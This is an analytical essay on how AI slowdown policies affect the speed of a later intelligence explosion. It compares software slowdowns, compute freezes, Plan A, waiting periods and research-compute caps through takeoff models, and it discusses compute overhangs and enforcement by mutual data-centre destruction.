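Both runs simulate faster investment, not a pause on software. Riché argues that a pause would have a similar effect, because either way developers reach the threshold with more spending and less advanced software. Raising investment early makes no difference if it would have reached its maximum before takeoff anyway.

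With ten times the investment and ten orders of magnitude of software progress left, Riché's formula gives a pace of software progress about twice as high, compared with 3.5 times as high in the derivation from the growth equation. Most of the increase again comes from the number of researchers, which raises the pace by a factor of 1.8. Having one more order of magnitude of software progress left adds only 10%, because the pace depends on how much is left. The formula also has no separate term for experiment compute.

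In Riché's model, better software doesn't increase research labour. Takeoff is fastest at the start and slows as the pools empty, so the model can't produce a software intelligence explosion. The fourth root also applies only to investment, although better chips would let developers run more copies for the same money. The model therefore probably understates the effect of a pause during which chips keep improving.

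Riché chose several parameters more or less arbitrarily and calls the results far more illustrative than predictive, but he found an effect in the same direction when he raised investment in Davidson's more detailed takeoff model. One reader objected that the model underestimates the benefits of increasing spending early because it treats the investment pool as fixed, when world spending on AI chips doubles every couple of years. With such growth during a pause, more hardware would be available when the pause ended.

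### When the extra speed disappears

A slowdown makes takeoff steeper only if compute has grown relative to software. If it holds back both in the same proportion, m is 1 and takeoff comes later but at the same speed. If it leaves developers with a tenth of the compute they would otherwise have had at the same capability, takeoff is 3.5 times slower. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models something close to the case where m is 1, because it assumes that algorithmic progress follows investment in compute.

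Limits on AI research might also remain after onset. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute, have independent auditors check the figures, and shift compute from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers. Its example company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research. A company with ten times as much total compute but a 15% cap would have only 2.3 times as much for that research, and takeoff would be 1.6 times as fast, compared with 3.5 times without the cap.

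The advantage would return if the cap ended just after onset. Compute for capabilities research would immediately rise 4.3-fold with no change in software, making progress 2.4 times as fast. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and they want governments to use that year to set up something more lasting, such as Plan A.

Plan A keeps its limits in place as AI improves. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out the plan as a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, explains in a podcast episode by Rodriguez and Cox that the aim is steady progress every year, with no intelligence explosion. While the limits hold, the unconstrained takeoff doesn't happen, and the formula describes the risk if someone breaks them.

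Fixed waiting times also reduce the advantage of extra compute. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) runs the AI Futures Project's takeoff model with a rule that developers must wait before using a new frontier model in their own research. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

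If a wait added 126 days in both worlds, the 98-day takeoff would take 224 days and the 28-day takeoff would take 154, so the delayed world's takeoff would be only about 1.5 times as fast. In practice, the wait might add more time in the delayed world, because the model in use would fall further behind over 60 days of faster progress.

Worse algorithms may also produce larger, slower models. The delayed world could then have as much total AI thinking as the on-schedule world, but spread across more copies that each think more slowly. If each copy thought half as fast, the pace of research could fall by as much as half, which would reduce the 3.5-fold advantage to 1.8. If experiments also had to grow with frontier runs, the advantage would start at only 1.8, and slower thinking could make takeoff slightly slower in the delayed world than in the on-schedule world.

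Finally, compute may grow more slowly during takeoff in the delayed world. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer and that investors prefer to check the returns on each expansion before funding the next. A developer who already has ten times the hardware might therefore take longer to multiply it again.

Compute growth during takeoff hardly matters if takeoff is very fast, since 98 days of growth at 180% a year increases compute by only about a third. But if AI at first only doubles the pace of software progress and r is 0.7, a thousandfold gain takes about 23 months. The on-schedule world's compute would grow sevenfold in that time. If the delayed world's compute barely grew over the same period, it would lose most of its hardware advantage before takeoff ended.

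### If AI takes over research gradually

A gradual onset complicates the comparison. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Davidson's best guess was that training AI that could readily do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that could do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. In the median simulation, developers achieved this increase in three years.

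With an effective-compute trigger, the delayed world is still 3.5 times as fast at each stage once the restrictions end. At the capability level where AI systems do half the research, for example, both worlds have the same number of human researchers and can run the same number of AI researchers, but the delayed world has ten times the experiment compute and more easy ideas left to find. The same is true when AI does 10% of the research or all of it.

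However, whether the whole takeoff looks faster or slower can depend on the starting point. Suppose that, without a slowdown, the first two of Davidson's four orders of magnitude take two years and the last two take one. A government almost stops software progress during the first half and then lifts the restriction. Most of the progress in that half now comes from growing compute, and the half takes four years. By its end, the developer has about eight times as much compute as it would have had at the same stage without the slowdown, so the last half takes about four months instead of twelve. The whole takeoff therefore takes about four years and four months instead of three years, even though its last half is faster.

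With the slowdown, the whole transition takes 4.3 years instead of three, although its second half is about three times as fast. Takeoff is therefore slower when measured from the point where AI can do a fifth of the tasks, but faster when measured from the halfway point, where systems are more capable and possibly more dangerous.

A slowdown in 2027 might well come partway through this transition. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers from METR's report on Anthropic that AI is already making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. This puts the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario of a rapid takeoff. All the update's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

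But some parts of research may take much longer to automate. ronbodkin adapts the AI Futures Project's model to distinguish two kinds of research judgement. One is choosing small experiments whose results will hold in larger ones, which developers can check fairly easily. The other is knowing whether a better test result means a more useful model, which is harder to measure and may require real-world experience. In the baseline, the second skill improves a sixth as fast as the first, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work arrives in February 2029. If both skills improve equally fast, it arrives in June 2027.

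More chips may do little to speed up learning that depends on experience. ronbodkin cites the writer Tom Reed's argument that, outside programming, much of the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy. If Reed is right, ten times the compute would shorten the early part of takeoff much more than the end. But a slowdown would also give companies extra years to collect that data by using existing AI, so developers might begin takeoff with more of it as well as more chips.

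## How algorithms and compute drive each other

In the previous section's calculations, software progress slowed while compute kept growing at its old rate. This may be hard to arrange. More compute can improve software, so a rule against new algorithms might slow software progress less than intended. Slower software progress could also leave companies with less money and less reason to buy chips, so compute might not accumulate.

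### Algorithms that need scale

Some algorithms barely help until training runs are large, as in the earlier mixture-of-experts example. Researchers measure how much an algorithm helps by its compute-equivalent gain. If a new method matches the old one's performance with a third of the compute, its gain is threefold. An algorithm is scale-dependent if its gain grows with the size of the training run.

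*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) sorts the innovations in well-documented language models since about 2017 by whether they need large amounts of compute. Josephson's team tested several of these innovations on a small version of GPT-2, and three that work at any scale gave a combined 3.5-fold gain. Published estimates for innovations that need large amounts of compute were 10- to 50-fold or more, mostly because of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

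The team ran its tests at only one small scale, so the sorting depends heavily on other people's results. One of its examples, multi-query attention, is also weak. This technique reduces the memory a model needs, and it attracted little interest in 2019 but became important in larger models. However, it mainly makes models cheaper to run, and engineers could have calculated that benefit without training a large model.

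Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured scale dependence directly. Earlier research had estimated that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When the group removed individual improvements from a small Transformer, most turned out to be worth less than a factor of two. The group then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. Extending these curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 gives the following gains, which multiply:

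| Source of the gain | Gain in efficiency by 2023 |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early Transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that help equally at any scale | 2.6 times |
| Total | 3,360 times |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. A developer who kept using very small training runs might have gained only about 20-fold over the same period. Much of the apparently steady flow of discoveries may therefore have come from just two discoveries, combined with much more hardware.

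The measured pace of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger modern Transformers appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but shows only a constant twofold advantage, with no further progress, when compared with a standard Transformer.

However, the largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude in compute, a leap Epoch AI calls heroic. Gundlach and colleagues also varied the difference between the two scaling exponents by 25% in either direction. Even with the curves fixed at a measured point, the total gain ranged from 485 to about 36,000.

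Better data is the main rival explanation. In one early case, researchers trained a small model on a larger one's outputs and kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI thinks both data and scale matter. But scale can't easily explain why, as Epoch notes, models improved in the year before its February 2026 review without much growth in training compute.

Scale may also matter more than these experiments suggest. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, whereas two other papers estimate 7-fold and 20-fold gains that keep growing with compute. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably needs scale too, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, though nobody has measured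 that effect cleanly.

### Why a larger computer makes software harder to hold back

If researchers stop looking for new algorithms while compute grows, the undiscovered ones become more valuable and easier to notice. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. Even a badly built Transformer might then beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a well-built one, so almost anyone who tried it would see the difference. Some methods that don't work at all today could also become useful with more compute. *AI 2040* would test this, since it slows algorithmic progress while letting the largest training runs grow from 10^26 operations to 10^32 by 2035.

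Existing algorithms can also improve without further research. Suppose that half of the tenfold annual gain in software, on a logarithmic scale, comes from known algorithms working better in larger runs. A complete ban on new algorithms would then only halve the pace of software progress. For the developer in the earlier example, who is two orders of magnitude short of onset, the ban would delay onset by nine months instead of 3.1 years, and the later takeoff would be 1.5 times as fast instead of 5.8 times.

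But if a slowdown does hold software back, scale dependence could make the eventual takeoff much steeper. Models usually assume that capability is proportional to A · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) · T

Here better algorithms help only until A reaches T, and then the developer needs more compute to benefit from them. Suppose A and T are both 1 at onset in the on-schedule world. Better algorithms then add nothing without more compute, so software alone can't drive a takeoff. In the delayed world, T is 10 and A is 0.1 at onset, which gives the same capability, but developers can improve their algorithms a hundredfold before they need more compute.

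Real algorithms are less extreme, and they may depend less on scale than past progress suggests. Researchers may have concentrated on methods suited to large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that get more from a fixed amount.

### How measurement changes the estimate

Scale dependence is one reason r, the returns to research, may be lower with compute fixed than past data suggest. Davidson accepts this but argues that the size of the overestimate depends on which algorithms a company compares.

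Suppose a company trains a model with 1 unit of compute in 2025 and another with 3 units in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would need 10 units to match the 2026 model, the usual calculation gives a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. To remove the effect of scale, the company should also use the 2026 algorithms to train a smaller model with only 1 unit. If the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 units to match that smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

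Davidson expects the real error to be small because companies probably measure progress every few months, whereas a comparison with LSTMs covers many years of compute growth. Davidson invented the numbers in the example, so they don't show how large the true error is. But they would lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, so a fairly small correction could decide whether progress accelerates. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the measurements that would settle it.

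This reply concerns a takeoff that lasts months, during which compute barely changes. But a slowdown might last years. At 2.5-fold growth a year, compute would grow about 16-fold in three years, enough to make known algorithms noticeably more useful and new ones easier to find.

### When software follows compute

In the model behind *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, software depends on compute even more directly. Experiments are the only input to software research, so steady progress follows the rule used earlier to estimate r, with experiment compute as the whole research input:

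growth of software = (λ/β) · growth of experiment compute

If compute growth halves, software growth also halves after a short adjustment. Training compute and software are then both growing at half their old rates, so time horizons lengthen half as fast.

The seven-year delay to month-long tasks at 80% reliability, mentioned earlier, comes from applying this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. At 50% reliability the delay is four years, from 2029 to 2033, because that milestone is closer and less of the progress towards it comes after the slowdown.

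The researchers tested this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both, time horizons rose with training compute at similar rates, as their model predicts, although the largest models did slightly worse than a straight line would suggest. If that flattening is real, AI that succeeds at week-long tasks half the time would be delayed by seven years instead of two. AI progress has sped up since these forecasts, so the dates are probably too late, but the link between compute growth and software growth could still hold.

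On this model, a government can't slow software progress for long without limiting the compute for experiments. The paper also sketches a version that includes human researchers, which gives labour two-thirds of the weight in research and assumes their number grows 1.6-fold a year. If experiment compute grew 2.5-fold a year, freezing the number of researchers would eventually cut software growth by only about half, because the growing supply of experiments would sustain the rest.

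### Stopping compute growth in a takeoff model

The AI Futures Project's takeoff model allows AI labour to drive research, so it can show what happens to takeoff as well as to onset. In the following runs, compute for training and experiments stops growing, but research on algorithms continues. The second column shows when the Automated Coder arrives:

| Compute growth | Automated Coder | Time from there to superintelligence |
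|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

The timing matters so much because the rule stops compute from growing but leaves developers with all the chips they already have, so nothing changes on the first day. If experiment compute would otherwise have tripled every year, then after one year developers have a third of what they would have had, and after two years they have a ninth. Taking away nine-tenths of their chips, by contrast, would slow them down immediately.

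A rough calculation explains the nine-year delay. Experiment compute currently triples each year and the number of researchers doubles. By the model's estimates, the extra experiments supply about 70% of the growth in research effort. When compute stops growing, software progress therefore slows over many years towards 30% of its normal pace, averaging about 50% over the first twelve years. Training compute, which had provided roughly half of all AI progress, now adds nothing. Overall progress falls to about a quarter of its former pace, so the Automated Coder takes twelve years to arrive instead of three.

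Stopping growth in 2029 leaves much less time for the shortage to build up, so the wait for the Automated Coder lengthens only from about 1.2 years to 2.2. The effect on takeoff is larger, because the shortage keeps growing relative to the original path and experiments limit what the new AI labour can do. In this model, extra coding labour alone can increase research effort at most 15-fold.

In these runs, which slow compute rather than software, developers with less compute at onset have a slower takeoff, as the formula in the previous section also implies. For the 2029 run, the formula gives a takeoff 1.6 to 2.1 times slower, and the model gives one about three times slower, probably in part because compute also does not grow during the takeoff. Neither result shows that companies would keep adding chips if governments slowed software instead.

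The forecasters have updated their expectations since the dates in the table, and now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If they are right, stopping compute growth at the start of 2027 would probably delay onset slightly and make takeoff much longer, as in the 2029 run.

### Would companies keep buying chips?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, or tenfold in about two and a half years. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold, and Epoch AI finds no statistically significant evidence of a further slowdown since 2024.

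Training compute for frontier language models is growing faster still, about fivefold a year. The leading companies' compute has been able to grow faster than the world's supply because they don't yet use most of that supply. Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more closely on total chip production once they use a much larger share, perhaps within a few years.

Demand for chips depends partly on how quickly AI improves. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but that investors fund most of the companies' spending because they expect future returns. Nobody has a good estimate of how much a given improvement in capability adds to a company's budget.

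A rule that slows software progress could therefore raise or lower chip purchases. Investors who expected the rule to last might cancel data centres. Those who expected it to end just before recursive self-improvement might build more, since the company with the most chips would gain the most when it ended.

The next table returns to the developer who is two orders of magnitude short of onset and whose software now improves at half its normal pace. It assumes that onset depends on effective compute and compares the results with no slowdown at all:

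| Compute growth during the slowdown | Delay to onset | Compute at onset | Takeoff speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times a year, as before | 9 months | 2.1 times as much | 1.5 times as fast |
| 2.2 times a year | 12 months | 1.5 times as much | 1.3 times as fast |
| 1.7 times a year | 17 months | The same | The same |
| 1.3 times a year | 23 months | 0.6 times as much | 0.7 times as fast |

Growth of 1.7 times a year is about half as fast as growth of 2.8 times a year on a logarithmic scale, so compute and software have slowed in the same proportion. As a result, takeoff comes later but is no steeper.

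The break-even case occurs if compute growth moves exactly in proportion to capability growth. Slower software would then reduce chip purchases, which would slow capability further, until compute growth had also halved. The real link is probably weaker, at least at first, because companies can still find new customers for existing models and investors often pay for chips years before the revenue arrives. Some steepening therefore seems more likely than none, but a calculation that holds compute growth constant overstates it.

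### How long new compute takes to arrive

In its 2025 analysis of lead times, Epoch AI estimated that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four to five years. Each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds roughly a year.

Longer construction times also make investors wait longer to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 if its compute kept growing 2.2-fold a year. It estimated that longer lead times would delay the cluster to around 2035, reducing average growth over the decade to about 1.5-fold a year.

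Epoch AI says the effect could be half as strong. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size usually takes about two years. AI might also eventually speed up construction. Global sales figures don't clearly show a slowdown yet, but the forecast was about individual companies, which can grow for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

Slower algorithmic progress would take time to affect the supply of compute, because data centres take years to build. If a government imposed a slowdown in 2027, data centres already under construction would still open in 2028 and 2029. A slowdown of a year or two would therefore barely reduce the supply of chips, though it would also leave little time for extra compute to accumulate. In a longer slowdown, investors would see what the existing data centres earned before paying for the next ones, and compute growth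 could then fall well below its current rate.

### The rise in spending can happen only once

Compute has grown quickly partly because chips have improved and partly because companies have spent much more on them. Spending can't keep growing so much faster than the economy. *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance* (Gloor, 2023) uses the term "ramp-up" for the period when spending is still rising. After the ramp-up, compute grows mainly because each dollar buys more computing power.

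Gloor was answering the claim that limiting large training runs now would make a later takeoff faster. That claim holds only if transformative AI arrives after companies have ramped up their spending, because spending more now would then use up the room for a sudden increase later. If transformative AI arrives during the ramp-up, companies can still raise their spending sharply whether or not they spent more early, so spending more early mostly brings the danger forward.

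When a software slowdown delays onset, the amount of compute added each year also depends on whether the ramp-up has ended. If onset would otherwise come during the ramp-up, with compute growing 2.5-fold a year, each year of delay makes takeoff about 1.7 times as fast under the formula for an effective-compute trigger. If the ramp-up is already over and compute grows only, say, 1.4-fold a year, each year of delay makes takeoff just 1.2 times as fast.

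A delay past the end of the ramp-up also leaves less room to buy chips during takeoff. As with longer lead times, this matters only if takeoff lasts years.

Spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI says that building chips fast enough to maintain the leading companies' growth would require dramatic economic changes. The rapid growth in compute could therefore end within a few years. Suppose it ends in 2029, and slower algorithmic progress delays the start of recursive self-improvement from 2027 to 2031. Compute would grow about sixfold in the first two years of the delay but only twofold in the next two. The first two years of delay would make the eventual takeoff 2.7 times as fast, and the full four years would make it 4 times as fast. If compute kept growing at its current rate, the four-year delay would make takeoff 7.5 times as fast.

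## How the form of the slowdown changes the outcome

The simplest slowdown ends when recursive self-improvement begins, but most of the 2026 proposals would stay in force after AI can do AI research. They also restrict different things, so their effect on takeoff depends on what accumulates while they last. This can include chips and techniques that companies know about but are not allowed to use.

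### Plan A

In the scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, a co-author, as wanting the transition to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The plan is a recommendation, and Timewell, a Japanese website, reports that its authors give it only a 3% to 15% chance of happening.

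Under the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can inspect. They set a limit on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and these systems then spend years working out how to make superintelligence safe.

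Under Plan A, AI rises towards the ceiling mainly through larger training runs, while companies leave most new algorithms unused. One reason is that chips are easier to count than ideas. Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, leaving up to 1.5% hidden. If the inspected compute grew 100-fold and the hidden stock didn't grow, the hidden share would fall to about 0.015% of the total. Better algorithms, by contrast, could help a hidden project as much as the inspected ones.

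The other reason is safety. Even Tom Davidson, who criticises the plan in his writing for Forethought, thinks scaling up compute is probably the safer route. Developers with plenty of chips can run very large models that reason in readable text, whereas those with few chips are more likely to need smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read.

But Plan A is also an almost pure case of the delayed world. Compute grows for ten years while the software in use barely improves, and if the deal collapses, all of that compute becomes available for a takeoff.

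### How fast would takeoff be if Plan A collapsed?

Davidson compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds large structures out of dry tinder to study the fire. His Forethought critique bases its figures on the plan's supplement, in which the world's stock of compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033. That is 2.1 orders of magnitude over three years, or roughly 100-fold. One more year at that rate and six at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year add 1.9, bringing the total to about 10,000-fold by 2040.

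Davidson then applies the AI Futures Project's estimate that takeoff gets five times faster with each tenfold increase in compute. Takeoff would be 25 times as fast after a collapse in 2033 and 625 times as fast (rounded to 600 by Davidson) after one in 2040. An explosion that would have lasted a year would take about 15 days in the first case and 14 hours in the second.

The arithmetic is correct, though the 2040 figure depends heavily on how fast compute grows in the slower years. The supplement gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year for that period. Across that range, compute grows 2,500-fold to 40,000-fold by 2040, and takeoff is 240 to 1,600 times as fast.

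A bigger problem is that Davidson applies the fivefold estimate four times in a row, although it describes a single tenfold step. With an exponent of 0.55, the formula for two worlds at the same capability gives smaller multipliers of 13 and 160. If useful experiments have to grow with frontier training runs, the multipliers fall to about 3 and 10.

Waiting for experiments and training runs would also limit the speed-up. The next table shows how long takeoff would last under each assumption if it would have taken a year without Plan A:

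| Assumption | Collapse in 2033 | Collapse in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold estimate | 15 days | 14 hours |
| Fivefold estimate, with 7 days of unavoidable waiting | 21 days | 8 days |
| Fivefold estimate, with 30 days of unavoidable waiting | 43 days | 31 days |
| Formula with exponent 0.55 | 29 days | 2 days |
| Same formula, experiments grow with frontier runs | 115 days | 37 days |

Davidson's main point holds for 2033, since takeoff is much shorter than a year in every row. The 2040 figures are much less certain. Takeoff lasts a day or less only if compute has a steep effect and there is almost no waiting. With a month of waiting, seven more years of chip production shorten takeoff by only 12 days.

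The deal could also fail early. Astral Codex Ten notes that the Iran nuclear agreement barely lasted two years, although the START arms treaties held for decades. After two years of Plan A, there would be about 25 times as much compute, enough to make takeoff 6 to 10 times as fast before accounting for waiting.

The table may understate the danger in one respect. Without a slowdown, AI takes over research gradually, and the early stages give people some warning. Under Plan A, billions of expert-level AI systems are already working on safety and other problems by the mid-2030s. If the deal collapsed, a government could reassign many of them to capabilities research, which would skip most of the gradual stage.

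Davidson adds that Plan A might make possible an explosion that would not otherwise have happened. For example, a shortage of experiments might have limited software progress to six times today's pace. If that limit depends on the raw compute available for experiments, a hundredfold increase in compute would raise it to about 600 times today's pace. This added risk matters much more to someone who expected the bottleneck to hold than to someone who already considers takeoff almost certainly fatal.

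### Published but forbidden techniques

Plan A's published but forbidden algorithms would also form a software overhang. Nobody has estimated how large it would become, but a rough calculation indicates how much it might matter.

In the earlier example with an eightfold initial speed-up and returns to research of 1.2, a thousandfold improvement in software took 98 days, and the first tenfold improvement took 36 of those. A developer that had already finished forbidden techniques that together gave a tenfold improvement could skip those 36 days, more than a third of the total. But if chips had accumulated until the developer had 100 times the compute, the first tenfold improvement would take only about three days anyway, so the techniques would save little time.

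They would still make a collapse more dangerous, because a government that broke the deal could make the first tenfold improvement without doing any research, and that is the stage when outsiders would have the best chance of noticing that something had changed. The improvement might not be immediate, however. A better way of running an existing model can take effect the same day, but a better training method requires a new training run.

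Publication also gives everyone the same techniques. Davidson treats the number of projects capable of a fast explosion as a separate danger from the explosion's speed, and under Plan A both grow during the 2030s. The number grows because more companies and countries acquire enough chips, and all of them can use the published techniques. Governments that fear a rival might start an explosion first would then have a stronger reason to start one themselves.

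The size of the stock depends partly on whether compulsory publication slows research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) lists "discouraging capabilities research" as a benefit of making all AI research public. A company has less reason to pay for a discovery if its competitors get it at the same time. But one critic of the plan told the AI Futures Project that most advances in AI had come from people giving knowledge away, and cited Google's publication of the Transformer.

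Free publication spreads each discovery faster but reduces the money available for the next one. The loss of funding has probably become more important since the Transformer appeared, because testing new ideas at the frontier now costs far more. But governments and universities might fund research that companies no longer would, so Plan A could still produce a large stock of forbidden techniques.

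A critic of Plan A wanted to stop researchers from sharing results at all. The plan's proponents replied that this would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks, though they were open to stricter rules if governments wanted them. Another participant pointed out that a simple algorithmic breakthrough would have a much larger effect under Plan A than in a world where algorithms had kept improving and chips were scarce.

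### Enforcement by mutual destruction

The AI Futures Project accepts the dry tinder problem, writing in its August paper that excess compute "could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves". It proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country would put its data centres where the other could disable or destroy them, so that neither could gain by breaking the deal. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo places this under making progress reversible, one of the plan's four principles. If the deal collapsed, the chips built since it began would be destroyed.

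If this worked, it would remove most of the extra speed. Each country would draw on a reserve about as large as its stock of chips before the deal. The published techniques would remain, but better software on the same chips hardly changes the pace of research when returns are near 1.2. Takeoff would therefore start from a more advanced point but run at roughly its original speed.

Davidson doubts that enforcement would be quick enough. A government would have to detect a violation, decide what to do and act before takeoff had gone far. Each year of compute growth shortens the time available, but political decisions don't get any faster. A three-day delay would take up a fifth of a 15-day takeoff and outlast a one-day takeoff.

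Davidson's greatest concern is that a country that discovers a violation would choose not to act. Nuclear deterrence works if both sides hold back because each expects the other to retaliate. Under Plan A, the wronged country has to actually destroy the other's data centres and accept the loss of its own in return. It may also have to give up its chip factories and robots, since they could soon replace the lost data centres. By the late 2030s, these assets could make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that the chipmaker Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and giving up these assets would be a far greater sacrifice than keeping those controls.

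China would have another reason to hesitate. In the plan's projections for 2040, the US has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. The reserves would be split according to the shares from before the deal, when the US had 80% and China had 8%. Enforcement would therefore reduce China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth of it, just as a race began.

Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could eventually carry out the destruction without human approval. But Plan A gives AI final control over such decisions only around 2040, once people are confident that it is safe. Until then, enforcement would depend on human governments, whose leaders change and whose economies rely more on the chips every year. The threat is most believable in the deal's first years, when there is the least compute and the least need to destroy it.

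### Holding back hardware instead

In the Forethought critique, Davidson instead proposes banning new chips and chip factories and raising capabilities slowly through software. A staff member at Lightcone, an organisation that helped produce *AI 2040*, has a similar idea called "Plan A*", in which algorithms would keep improving but strict limits on compute would slow their progress. The staff member told the AI Futures Project that in many scenarios such limits might gain 15 to 30 years on their own.

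We can compare this with a software slowdown by returning to the developer who is two orders of magnitude of effective compute short of onset. The next table shows the effect of two different rules, using the same growth rates and 98-day takeoff as before:

| Rule | Time to onset | Compute at onset | Thousandfold software gain after onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | Same as usual | 98 days |
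| Software improves at half pace | 25 months | 2.1 times as much | 65 days |
| Compute frozen | 24 months | A quarter as much | 215 days |

The two rules delay the onset of recursive self-improvement by about the same amount but have opposite effects on the speed of takeoff. The developer with frozen compute has fewer easy ideas left and fewer chips for experiments at onset, so its takeoff is slower.

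Freezing compute could delay onset much longer, because software progress might also slow. If half of that progress normally comes from known algorithms working better in larger runs, onset takes four years instead of two. In the model behind *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a permanent freeze on experiment compute would eventually stop software progress. But that model rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, which a hardware freeze might fail to prevent.

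Davidson's design has a serious weakness. A freeze leaves no unused chips, but if the returns to research are above 1, software progress can still accelerate explosively on the chips that already exist. Governments would therefore also need to control the pace of software research. That control would matter most when AI could do the research itself, and it would be as hard to maintain as under Plan A.

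If the limits did collapse, though, the extra danger would arrive more slowly than under Plan A, where the hardware would already be running. Chips and data centres take so long to buy and build that a seven-month takeoff would be mostly over before much new hardware arrived.

Davidson also argues that governments should start with a hardware freeze because it keeps their options open. Nobody knows yet whether they can verify a deal quickly, eliminate hidden projects or keep algorithms from leaking. If they freeze hardware first and find that neuralese models are unsafe, they can build more chips and switch to scaling compute, although this will take time. If they build chips first and find that they can't enforce the deal, they will have to destroy enormously valuable data centres to switch to a freeze.

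The argument is persuasive about hardware, but it leaves out a similar problem with software. A government that can destroy a data centre, at great cost, still can't make people forget an algorithm. If countries spent five years improving algorithms and then decided that chips had been the safer route, they would still have the algorithms. Starting with software lets countries build more hardware later, but they can't then return to a world in which nobody knows how to build dangerous AI cheaply.

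Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous system needs. Astral Codex Ten gives this as a reason even Plan A can't last for many decades. If AI that once needed a data centre the size of a city could run on a university's computers, neither country could be confident of finding every hidden project. Plan A estimates that a project using hidden chips would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion, but leaked algorithms would shorten that time.

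Davidson recognises the problem and suggests improving security, favouring algorithms that work only at large scale, and designing software to run badly on anyone else's chips. These measures should help against small projects but would be less effective against a government that had hidden a large number of chips. The second also depends on researchers finding enough such algorithms.

A commenter on Forethought's newsletter raised two further objections. Progress through software is less predictable, because someone might find a new kind of system that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning while it works. It is also harder to govern. Inspectors can count chips, but governing software would require the US and China to agree on which research was safe, and they might argue about it instead.

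Davidson leans towards starting with software but isn't sure, and he suspects that the AI Futures Project isn't either. On takeoff speed alone, the hardware freeze is clearly better. The case for Plan A depends on its other advantages: more readable models and rules that inspectors can check. Those advantages may well justify a faster takeoff if the deal is very likely to hold, but they would help little if it collapsed.

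### Capping research compute

Governments can also let companies keep buying chips but limit how the chips are used. Larsen and Romeo Dean's proposal of November 2026 would cap capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027. The cap covers training, experiments, data generation and running AIs as researchers. It also covers work that improves both safety and capability, because companies could otherwise describe almost anything as safety research.

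Larsen and Dean give an example of a slightly looser limit, under which capabilities research falls from 64% of compute to 19%. About 70% of the freed compute goes to serving customers, and most of the rest goes to monitoring for misuse and to research that doesn't make models more capable. Companies would publish these figures perhaps every two weeks. With stronger auditing, Larsen and Dean think the error could stay near 6% even if companies tried hard to evade the rules.

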